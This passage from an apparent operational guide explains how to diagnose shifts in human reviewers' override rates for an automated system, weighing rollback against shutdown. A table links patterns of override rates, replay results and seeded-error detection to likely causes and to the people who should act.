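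Restoring an old version is usually quick and easy to reverse, so a team can do it before it is sure of the cause. Switching a system off completely needs more care. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that doing so can remove a safeguard if the system blocks unsafe outputs, and advise checking the fallback first.

Other combinations of results suggest different causes:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What can look the same | Who should act |
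| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log disagrees with final decisions | Recording error | A real change in overrides | Staff who maintain the log |
| Mix changes, rates within each kind of case steady | Workload variation | Software that relabels cases or causes resubmissions | Operations manager |
| Rate changes for all reviewers when a rule takes effect, replay unchanged | Policy change | A new screen or default introduced the same day | Manager who owns the rule |
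| Rate rises for a few reviewers, who also override more correct seeded cases | Inexperience or excess caution | Harder cases going to those reviewers, if nobody seeds the queue | Team leader or trainer |
| Rate falls, reviewers miss more seeded errors | Overload or over-trust | Software that has improved | Operations manager |
| Rate rises for all reviewers on one version, replay worse | Model fault | New training for all reviewers at the same time | Developers |
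| Rate rises, replay unchanged, second review finds more wrong outputs | Live data fault, or new cases the system handles badly | Warier reviewers | Data owners and developers |
| Rate steady, replay worse, reviewers miss more seeded errors | Model fault and weaker review together | Normal operation | Developers and operations manager |
| Mix shifts towards harder cases, replay also worse | Workload variation and model fault together | Workload variation alone | Operations manager and developers |
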